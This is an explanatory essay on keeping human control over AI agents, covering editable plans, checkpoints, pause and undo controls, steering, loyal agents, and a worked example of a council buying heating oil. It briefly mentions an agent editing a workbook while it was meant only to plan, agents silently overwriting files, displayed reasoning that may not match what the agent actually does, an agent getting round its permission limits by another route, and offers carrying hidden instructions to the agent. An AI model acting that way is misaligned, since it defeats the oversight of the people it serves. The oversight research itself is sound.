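The main objection to AI sovereignty is that it may give governments more power over their people without giving the people more power over the machines. An article in Just Security gives several examples. Thailand's science agency has released a model trained to understand Thai culture, in a country that heavily censors criticism of the monarchy. The United Arab Emirates, which has long used spyware against human rights defenders, is building vast AI infrastructure. China's police already use facial recognition to track protests.

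A domestic substitute can itself be dangerous. A scientist working on Iran's national AI platform said it was designed to function even if the country were completely disconnected from the global internet. That would protect Iranians from foreign sanctions, but it would also make it less disruptive for their government to cut them off, as it did during mass protests in January 2026.

Defenders of sovereignty can reply that foreign machines don't reliably protect citizens either. China and Vietnam require both foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. Governments also have legitimate reasons to want control, such as protecting sensitive official data and serving people whose languages foreign companies neglect. Just Security accepts these aims and recommends that governments assess a system's effects on human rights before deploying it, let affected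 communities comment, limit the data they collect, and allow data to be moved elsewhere.

The reply is persuasive for countries where courts, journalists and voters can enforce such safeguards. It is much weaker for countries where the government would be assessing itself. In those countries, a foreign model that the government can't alter may be one of the few sources of uncensored information. The second condition therefore requires that the society have a say in the rules. A ministry's control over a model meets this condition only if citizens can find out what the rules are, challenge them and get them changed.

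## Interface designs that preserve control

With an approval button, a person judges an action after the agent has already chosen it. Designers have proposed many ways to involve people earlier or let them do more than say yes or no. Few of these designs have been tested thoroughly, and most of the tests measured speed or satisfaction rather than control.

### Plans that people can see and edit

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems, identifies six patterns of interface features that regulators could require, and discusses the weaknesses of each. Ordinary software offers precedents, such as laws that require senders of marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button. A rule about the interface can also force changes to the underlying system. For example, a developer required to offer editable memory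 has to store that memory in a form people can edit.

| Pattern | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, plans and actions are visible | The displayed reasoning may not match what actually drove the agent |
| The user can interrupt the agent or take over | An interruption may leave an action half finished |
| The agent needs the user to watch it on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | The user may watch without paying attention |
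| The user writes rules for the agent | The agent may misread a vague rule |
| The user can read and correct the agent's memory | The developer may hide the option deep in a menu |
| The user can see whether the agent's sandbox, or sealed-off workspace, is intact | A poor measure may make a leaking sandbox look sound |

They recommend that regulators start with the design patterns developers have least reason to adopt on their own. For example, many developers already display an agent's reasoning, but few show whether the sandbox is still containing it. That priority seems sensible, although their analysis describes interface features without testing whether they help anyone.

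Visible plans are the most tested of these designs. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent drafts a plan, which the user can edit directly or by sending a message, and starts work only when the user accepts it. The plan mainly helps users express their aim, but it also gives them a list of expected steps to compare with the actual ones. However, the plan on the screen isn't the agent's internal plan, so the software has to translate every edit. If it translates one badly, the user will be reading a plan that the agent isn't following.

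Small studies suggest that people want to be able to revise such plans. Users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) often felt trapped in a poor plan after their first prompt. Based on a trial of an early version of its system with six people, *Plover* (2026) recommends letting users change one step without regenerating the whole plan and clearly marking what changed.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled trial at Microsoft. Twenty-four people who regularly used spreadsheets each did two similar tasks, such as making a household budget and a weekly schedule. For one task, the agent started work at once. For the other, it first asked clarifying questions and wrote a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. A separate agent did the planning, and it could read the workbook but had no tools to edit it. Kumar and colleagues had first given one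 agent instructions for both stages, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning.

| | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that people stated in answer to the agent's questions | 44% | 3% |
| Requirements that people stated after seeing the agent's work | 14% | 41% |
| Average time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Average text the model generated | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

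The finished workbooks were much alike, but people preferred planning on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it on the screen. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, so the questions probably helped more than the editable plan did. The tasks were also short and personal, and nobody stood to lose much from a poor budget. Users reject Claude Code's plans more often than its single actions, which suggests that people may edit more when they have more to object to.

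### Where to put the checkpoints

A plan can't prevent mistakes that the agent makes later. Someone has to check the work as it proceeds, and checking has a cost.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result was wrong, people typically went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything that followed. An early mistake that nobody notices until the end therefore takes a lot of work to fix.

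A simplified version of the problem shows how often to check. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, redoing a step takes *r* minutes, and each step goes wrong with probability *q*. Checking every *k* steps costs *c*/*k* minutes per step. A mistake spoils about *k*/2 steps on average before the next check, which adds an expected *qrk*/2 minutes per step. The total is smallest when:

*k* = √(2*c* / *qr*)

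If a check takes 5 minutes, redoing a step takes 10 minutes and one step in ten goes wrong, the best interval between checks is about three steps. For a better agent that makes a mistake once in a hundred steps, the best interval is ten steps.

Zhou and colleagues used a more detailed model to place checkpoints, and tested it with 48 people who supervised agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred having checkpoints.

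The trial is good evidence that a few checks in the right places can save time. It is weaker evidence about control, because the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the participants knew they were there to look for mistakes. An officer on duty after several quiet months would probably be less alert.

The formula also assumes that the agent can redo a step. If it can't, *r* is effectively very large, and the best interval shrinks until there is a check before every such step. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the council, this means one early check, when the agent has listed the merchants it will approach, and another before each signature, but none for the emails in between.

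### Intervening without shutting the system down

Some trucks have an assistant that brakes to prevent collisions. It can brake unnecessarily when cars join the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off where this happens and forget to switch it back on. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. The assistant then resumes and signals that it is active again.

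Herrmann calls a system "intervenable" if people can make temporary, exceptional changes while it stays ready to resume normal operation. An emergency stop, in contrast, ends the process and may require an awkward restart, so people hesitate to use it. Permanently changing the settings affects everyone who uses the system afterwards. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob that changes the amount of water for one cup, so the next person still gets the usual coffee.

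Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they require. One of the examples is an automatic ordering system for a warehouse, so the levels are easy to apply to fuel.

| Level | What the officer might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Pause | Hold one order until a storm has passed |
| 2. Override one decision | Change the quantity in one order |
| 3. Change a rule for the present case | Allow 8% extra for the local merchant, this time only |
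| 4. Change something to see what happens | Ask which merchant would win if the limit were 3% |
| 5. Change how the system treats some future cases | Hold all orders from one merchant until it updates its guarantees |
| 6. Change several connected processes | Delay deliveries to the pool and library without leaving the school short |

Most of these help people change course in time. The "what if" changes at level 4 also help them see how the agent decides, which a written explanation may not reveal. Herrmann wants the system to record interventions, because an officer who makes the same exception every week probably needs a new rule.

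No trial has tested the whole idea. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of planning, not from experiments, and knows of no complete interface of this kind. Interventions are also difficult to study in a laboratory because the occasions for them are rare and hard to predict. One likely failure is that a pause ends too soon. If the officer holds an order until midnight and the storm lasts until morning, the agent will send a lorry into it, so some pauses should end when a condition is met instead of at a set time. Herrmann also warns that many employees will reject an AI system's decision only if their organisation backs them. An officer who expects blame for choosing a more expensive merchant may never use the controls.

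Designers can limit what an agent can do by narrowing its permissions. It may be better to tie these permissions to the stages of a task than to write general rules in advance, because the people who wrote such rules did worst in Yan's experiment. The council's agent could have read-only access while it studied last winter's records, then permission to write to merchants in October. It could never sign a contract, because separate software would hold the signing key. Even this could fail if the agent found another route to the same result. For example, it may still be able to email a merchant "we accept", and a court might hold the council to it.

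### Undoing what an agent has done

Undoing an agent's work is harder than undoing typing because the work changes both the agent and its environment. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that telling an agent about its mistake doesn't restore the files it altered. If someone restores only the files, the agent's notes may describe a situation that no longer exists. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore returns the agent's context and environment to the same earlier checkpoint, and keeps a separate record of what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

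Recovery works fairly often in tests. *PrecogUI* (2026) tested an agent that operates screens the way a person does. The agent tried to recover in 12% to 19% of test episodes, depending on the set of tasks, and around 70% to 73% of those episodes succeeded. But the tests used only reversible tasks, and the paper recommends explicit confirmation from the user before real transactions.

It is also hard to know which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated the reversibility of 536 agent tools on a five-level scale. Whether someone could undo an action depended on its details, on whether the system had saved the earlier state, and on what had happened since. The tools' own labels disagreed with the draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable labels. The ratings are uncertain too, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved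 matched the originals.

People can't undo damage they haven't noticed. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a folder as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted. Other effects can't be undone even when people know about them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying these effects beforehand and controlling them more strictly, since people can at best compensate for them.

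Revealing the council's price limit may be harder to reverse than signing a contract. If the agent tells a merchant that the council would pay up to 80p a litre, no checkpoint can undo the disclosure, whereas a contract can include a right to cancel. If a merchant allowed cancellation within 48 hours for an extra 0.2p a litre, for example, that right would cost the council £500 on 250,000 litres.

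### Direct manipulation and the debate of 1997

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, coined the term "direct manipulation" in the early 1980s for interfaces that keep the things people care about on the screen and let them act on those things in small, quick, reversible steps. Dragging a file into a folder is a familiar example. In one of Shneiderman's systems, people searched a collection of films by moving sliders for features such as length and year, and the screen updated as they moved them to show the films that matched.

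In 1997, Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences. Maes built agents that learned a user's habits and acted on them, for example by filtering email. Shneiderman argued that people want predictable systems they can master, and that agents would make it unclear who was responsible for a result. Maes replied that people faced more information and tasks than they could handle by hand, and that many lacked the training or time to manage every step. She also said that agents still needed good interfaces, and that users should be able to understand and overrule them. By the end, the two disagreed less than their talk titles suggested.

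Maes was right that people would delegate, but a text box does not meet Shneiderman's requirements because it shows neither the available options nor the effect of a request before the agent acts on it. Zhou and colleagues write that the spread of agents has made the debate between Maes and Shneiderman newly urgent. Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher, reports that scientists and technologists are tired of rewriting prompts, and that one of them would sometimes rather do the work directly. Cohoon recommends sliders that constrain an AI system, previews of proposed changes, and easy ways to stop and undo.

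Instead of the word "modest", the council could use a slider to set the largest premium it would pay a local merchant. Suppose a distant merchant offers the cheapest oil at 75p a litre and the local one charges 77p, which is 2.7% more. With the slider at 2%, the screen would show the distant merchant winning. At 3%, it would show the local merchant winning and the council paying £5,000 extra over the winter. The councillors could then discuss whether buying locally is worth £5,000.

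A small trial supports designs of this kind. It tested DirectGPT, a 2024 research prototype that let people edit text, code and drawings by selecting parts of them and applying reusable commands. People worked about 50% faster with it than with ordinary ChatGPT, and they wrote fewer and shorter prompts. The benefit could be smaller for a fuel purchase, because the trial tested editing, where people can immediately see whether a change is right.

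Sliders let users adjust only what the designer thought of, so the interface should keep the text box and put the sliders beside it to show how the agent has interpreted what the user typed.

### Dials inside the model

Researchers can also adjust a model's internal values while it runs. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*, and some directions in the space of these numbers correspond roughly to concepts, which researchers call features. If *v* is the direction for a concept, the software can add *αv* to *h*, and the number *α* works like a dial for the strength of that concept.

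In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models and strongly amplified it. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. More practical controls might adjust a model's caution or formality, which people find hard to set precisely in words.

The trials have been discouraging so far. When Anthropic tested features related to social bias, moderate settings changed the model's answers without much harm to its abilities, but some features also changed biases that their labels didn't mention. A dial marked "caution" could make the council's agent refuse good offers as well as bad ones. AxBench, a comparison published in 2025, found that ordinary prompts steered models better than any of the internal methods it tested. These experiments used older models, and the methods may have improved since.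 A council also can't adjust the internal features of a rented model unless the provider supplies the dials, so controls outside the model are more practical for now.

### Structured work that leaves the judgement to a person

A chat assistant tends to deliver a finished answer, and people may accept it without examining how the parts fit together. The Metaformalism Copilot, an open-source tool that grew out of an AI safety research programme, breaks the work into pieces that a person can judge one at a time. For a mathematical argument, it works like this:

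1. The user pastes in the argument, which may be anything from a rough note to a paper. The tool splits it into definitions, supporting claims and conclusions, and draws a graph showing which depend on which. The user can edit the graph.
2. For each claim, an AI model drafts a precise version in ordinary mathematical notation. The user compares the draft with what they meant and corrects it.
3. The tool translates the corrected version into Lean and runs the proof checker. If the check fails, the user and the model both get the error messages and can try again.
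4. The tool starts with the claims that depend on nothing else and works towards the conclusions, so each proof can use the ones before it.

The second step is meant to catch mismatches between the formal statement and what the user intended, like the one Hansen's team found in the Navier-Stokes proof. The tool therefore lets people spend their time on questions that no checker can settle, and helps them see what matters and take responsibility for the result.

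The council could use the same structure for a much simpler argument. Suppose the agent concludes that the care home will always have at least ten days' oil. The graph would show three assumptions under that conclusion: the home burns at most 300 litres a day, the agent reorders when 3,600 litres are left, and a lorry arrives within two days. The home uses up to 600 litres while it waits, which leaves at least 3,000, or ten days' supply. An officer who remembers last January's snow can change two days to five and see the reserve fall to 2,100 litres, or seven days. The officer needs to know the roads to make this change, but not programming or logic.

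For claims about evidence, the tool suggests hypotheses, searches an academic database with a query the user can edit, and proposes changes to the text one by one. Reviewing many changes this way could bring back approval fatigue.

Only the developer and a few friends have used the tool, and it has had no controlled trial. According to the developer, the Lean translation often fails, the tool doesn't always split arguments finely enough, and the calls to AI models can get expensive. The design also depends on the first split being correct. If the graph leaves out an assumption, it still looks tidy, and the user may trust it more than ordinary prose.

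### Steering a model's output by hand

"Cyborgism" proposes that alignment researchers use language models as extensions of their own thinking instead of as assistants that do tasks for them. Its best-known tool, Loom, generates several continuations of a text and displays them as branches of a tree. The user picks a promising branch, edits it if necessary, and generates new continuations from that point. They can return to any earlier branch. Cyborgism's advocates originally intended the method for base models, which are trained only to predict text, because they thought models trained as assistants would bring in preferences of their own.

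They claimed that only the human steers in such a system. If so, the method would let people use a powerful model without giving up control.

But the model also steers the text within each branch. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies 3 bits of information. By Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter, a hundred-word continuation contains roughly 500 bits, so the model supplies nearly all of them. A few bits are enough to direct a thermostat because its owner knows what temperature they want, but a writer using Loom often discovers what they think by reading the branches. If all eight lean the same way, the writer can choose freely among them and still be led in that direction.

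In a 2023 experiment, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. It completed sentences, whereas Loom offers a tree of possible continuations, so Loom might have a smaller effect. Loom's users say that seeing many continuations side by side makes each one look arbitrary and so less persuasive than a single confident reply. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

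Researchers could fairly easily test whether a model influences the conclusions people reach when using it. They could give people the same question and the same tool, vary only which way the model leans, and see whether the conclusions change with the model.

Cyborgism also takes a lot of attention and practice, and an early enthusiast reported that GPT-3 had helped with alignment research mostly in indirect ways. Cyborgism is unsuitable for supervising hundreds of purchases, but it might suit a single important document. For example, the officer could compare five drafts of the opening letter to merchants and combine the best parts.

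### Interfaces from someone other than the provider

A model provider may have commercial reasons not to build any of these designs. But the interface doesn't have to come from the provider, and some researchers think people should be able to shape their own interfaces.

*What, if not agency?* describes the views of Sahil, an AI safety researcher who criticises the chatbot as a design. A chatbot suggests an automated human who does the work, whereas Sahil wants AI to be infrastructure that enhances what people do. In the programme Sahil calls "Live Machinery", people no longer have to fit their work to one fixed format, because AI adapts the format to each person as needed. For example, a textbook writer might write down the ideas and let AI produce a different book for each reader. Malleable software, a similar but older and more modest idea, means programs that users can reshape without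 asking the developer.

The council's records could support several such views. The councillors might see spending against the budget, the officer a table of offers, and the manager of the care home the number of days of oil left. Each would see what matters to them, but they could stop talking about the same thing. If the councillors' view counts oil that the agent has ordered and the manager's view counts only oil in the tank, both could look right while the home runs short. An AI system that generates a view also determines what is left out, so somebody has to check the view against the original records. Live Machinery is still a set of ideas and workshops, with no trials to show how often such problems would occur.

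### Agents with a duty of loyalty

An independent interface would help more if the agent behind it also worked for the user. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) want users to be able to send their own agents to online services. They draw on the law of agency, under which anyone who acts for someone else owes that person loyalty, care and obedience. An agent with these duties couldn't take a commission for favouring one merchant, or collect data for its provider while shopping for the user.

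They claim that such agents could shift power from platforms to users. An agent can compare prices across sites, challenge unfair charges, cancel subscriptions and carry a user's information from one service to another. This makes it easier to leave a platform. Agents could also detect that thousands of users have the same complaint and help them act together.

The main obstacle, in their view, is no longer technical, because platforms can block agents and have the law largely on their side. They report that Amazon's terms restrict automated access, and that in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a court has been moving towards a standard under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Pattison and colleagues propose three principles instead:

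- If a user is entitled to use a service, they should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent.
- Agents should identify themselves, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents.
- Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means.

One objection to the first principle is that a platform may already forbid customers to lend their accounts to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend gets a benefit they would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent is not a potential customer and gains nothing for itself. That is true of the software, but its provider might learn a great deal from millions of visits to Amazon. Their reply therefore depends on somebody enforcing the duty of loyalty, which would prohibit the provider from using the data this way.

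Agents also impose costs on platforms. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can produce 20 times as much traffic as a person would, and agents don't look at the advertisements that pay for many sites. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law already lets people block advertisements, that platforms may limit agents to prevent real harm, and that agents could make small payments for what they read. This is persuasive for a company like Amazon, but less so for a local newspaper that may lose its advertising revenue before anyone has set up the payments.

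Whether loyal agents would curb platforms' power depends on who supplies them. If three companies supplied nearly all of them, those companies could become the new platforms, and they would know more about their users than a shop ever did. A duty of loyalty would limit how they could use that position, but courts would need a way to detect breaches. One way would be to vary which seller pays the provider, as in the flight experiment.

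### The council's interface, redesigned

Suppose the council's current interface has a text box, 20 approval prompts, a stop button, and a summary that the agent writes. A group of councils then commissions a new interface from an independent company. The provider still supplies the agent, and its contract requires it to disclose any payments from merchants.

In September, the agent can read the council's records but can't contact anyone. It asks questions and drafts a one-page plan. The councillors set the slider for the local merchant at 5% after seeing what that would have cost last winter, and they write down two limits: no contract longer than one winter, and no invented rival offers. The officer then tests the agent for an afternoon on made-up offers, including some bad ones, and asks it what it would do in a week of snow.

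In October, the officer checks the list of merchants before the agent writes to them. A separate program scans outgoing messages for acceptances and for the council's maximum price. The agent negotiates without further approvals.

Before each contract, the officer sees the chosen offer beside the three best rejected ones, all in the merchants' own words. The page also shows the assumptions behind the delivery schedule. The officer has until noon the next day to decide, and the council can cancel within 48 hours of signing. During the winter, the officer can pause or change individual orders, and a safe stop keeps existing deliveries running. Nobody can raise the maximum price during a negotiation. The council still buys one month's oil by phone.

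| Question | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person express the aim? | Partly. The officer can type anything but can't tell how the agent will interpret it | Mostly. The officer can see how the agent has interpreted the instructions, though nobody can list every wish |
| Can the person see what matters? | Barely. The agent writes its own summary | Mostly. The original offers are visible, but offers from merchants the agent never approached are not |
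| Can the person change course in time? | Rarely. The prompts come late, and stopping the agent doesn't cancel a contract | Yes before signing and for 48 hours afterwards. Later changes cost money |
| Can the person answer for the result? | Not fairly. The officer signs without the information or time to judge | Yes for the choice of contract. The provider has to answer for hidden faults in the model |

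The new interface still has weaknesses. The software that screens messages may miss a cleverly worded acceptance, and a merchant could hide instructions to the agent in an offer. The provider could update the model in November and change how it negotiates, so the officer would have to repeat the September trial after every update. Merchants with online ordering systems might refuse to deal with the agent, and the officer would then have to phone them.

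### What it costs and who pays

These rough, invented figures illustrate the cost. Answering 20 prompts takes the officer about an hour. The new interface might take 20 hours: two for planning, four for the trial run, one for the list of merchants, five for contracts and eight for buying a month's oil by phone. At £30 an hour, the extra 19 hours cost £570. If the software costs £60,000 a year and 30 councils share it, each pays £2,000. The right to cancel adds £500. The total is £3,070, or about 1.6% of a £190,000 purchase.

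The new interface would pay for itself if it prevented a £7,500 loss, like the one from a weak negotiating agent, in about two winters out of five, and sooner if it kept a care home from going cold. That makes it a reasonable investment for the group of 30 councils, but a very poor one for a single council that had to pay the whole £60,000. For a £5,000 purchase, even the officer's extra time would be hard to justify.

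The provider could build the interface more cheaply but may earn less from it. In the Microsoft trial, people who planned first took 18% longer, while the model generated about 35% less text. A provider that charges by the token therefore makes less money from users who plan. Councils could pay jointly, as in the example, or a government could fund a shared interface as it funds other public software. Lawmakers could also require every provider to include some of the features, which would spread the cost across all customers. Feng and colleagues' priority makes sense here because public money and legal requirements are most useful for features the market won't supply.

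Councils may find it harder to get skilled staff than money. The new interface requires an officer who knows about oil, lorries and local roads and has 20 hours to spare. A small council may have only one such person, who may retire. Simpler controls help a newcomer operate the system, but they don't provide the judgement that the assumptions page requires.

### Control or the feeling of control

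A sceptic could say that these designs only make people feel in control, and Kumar and colleagues' trial provides some of the best evidence for this. Fourteen of the 24 participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it on the screen, and the results were about the same as without a plan. In Yan's experiment, too, people's feeling of control did not show how well they were protected.

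A control that people rarely use can still be valuable if it works when they need it. Some of the designs also had effects that don't depend on how users feel. Checkpoints saved time in Zhou and colleagues' trial, and simulated users who took part in their agents' negotiations got better deals. The objection is right that satisfaction ratings are nearly worthless as evidence of control. It also points to a gap in the research, because none of the trials of plans, checkpoints or direct manipulation measured how many harmful actions people stopped.

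The councils could measure this before paying for a second year by planting bad contracts among good ones and comparing how many of the bad ones officers refused through each interface. If officers' true refusal rates for bad contracts were 20% with one interface and 50% with the other, testing about 40 bad contracts on each would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, as long as one officer's mistakes didn't affect another's. The councils should also count how many good contracts officers refused, because an officer who refused every contract would catch all the bad ones but leave the school without oil.

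A third group of officers could use a copy of the new interface in which the slider and the plan editor had no effect. If they felt as much in control as the others, the councils would know to ignore the ratings and look only at the contracts.
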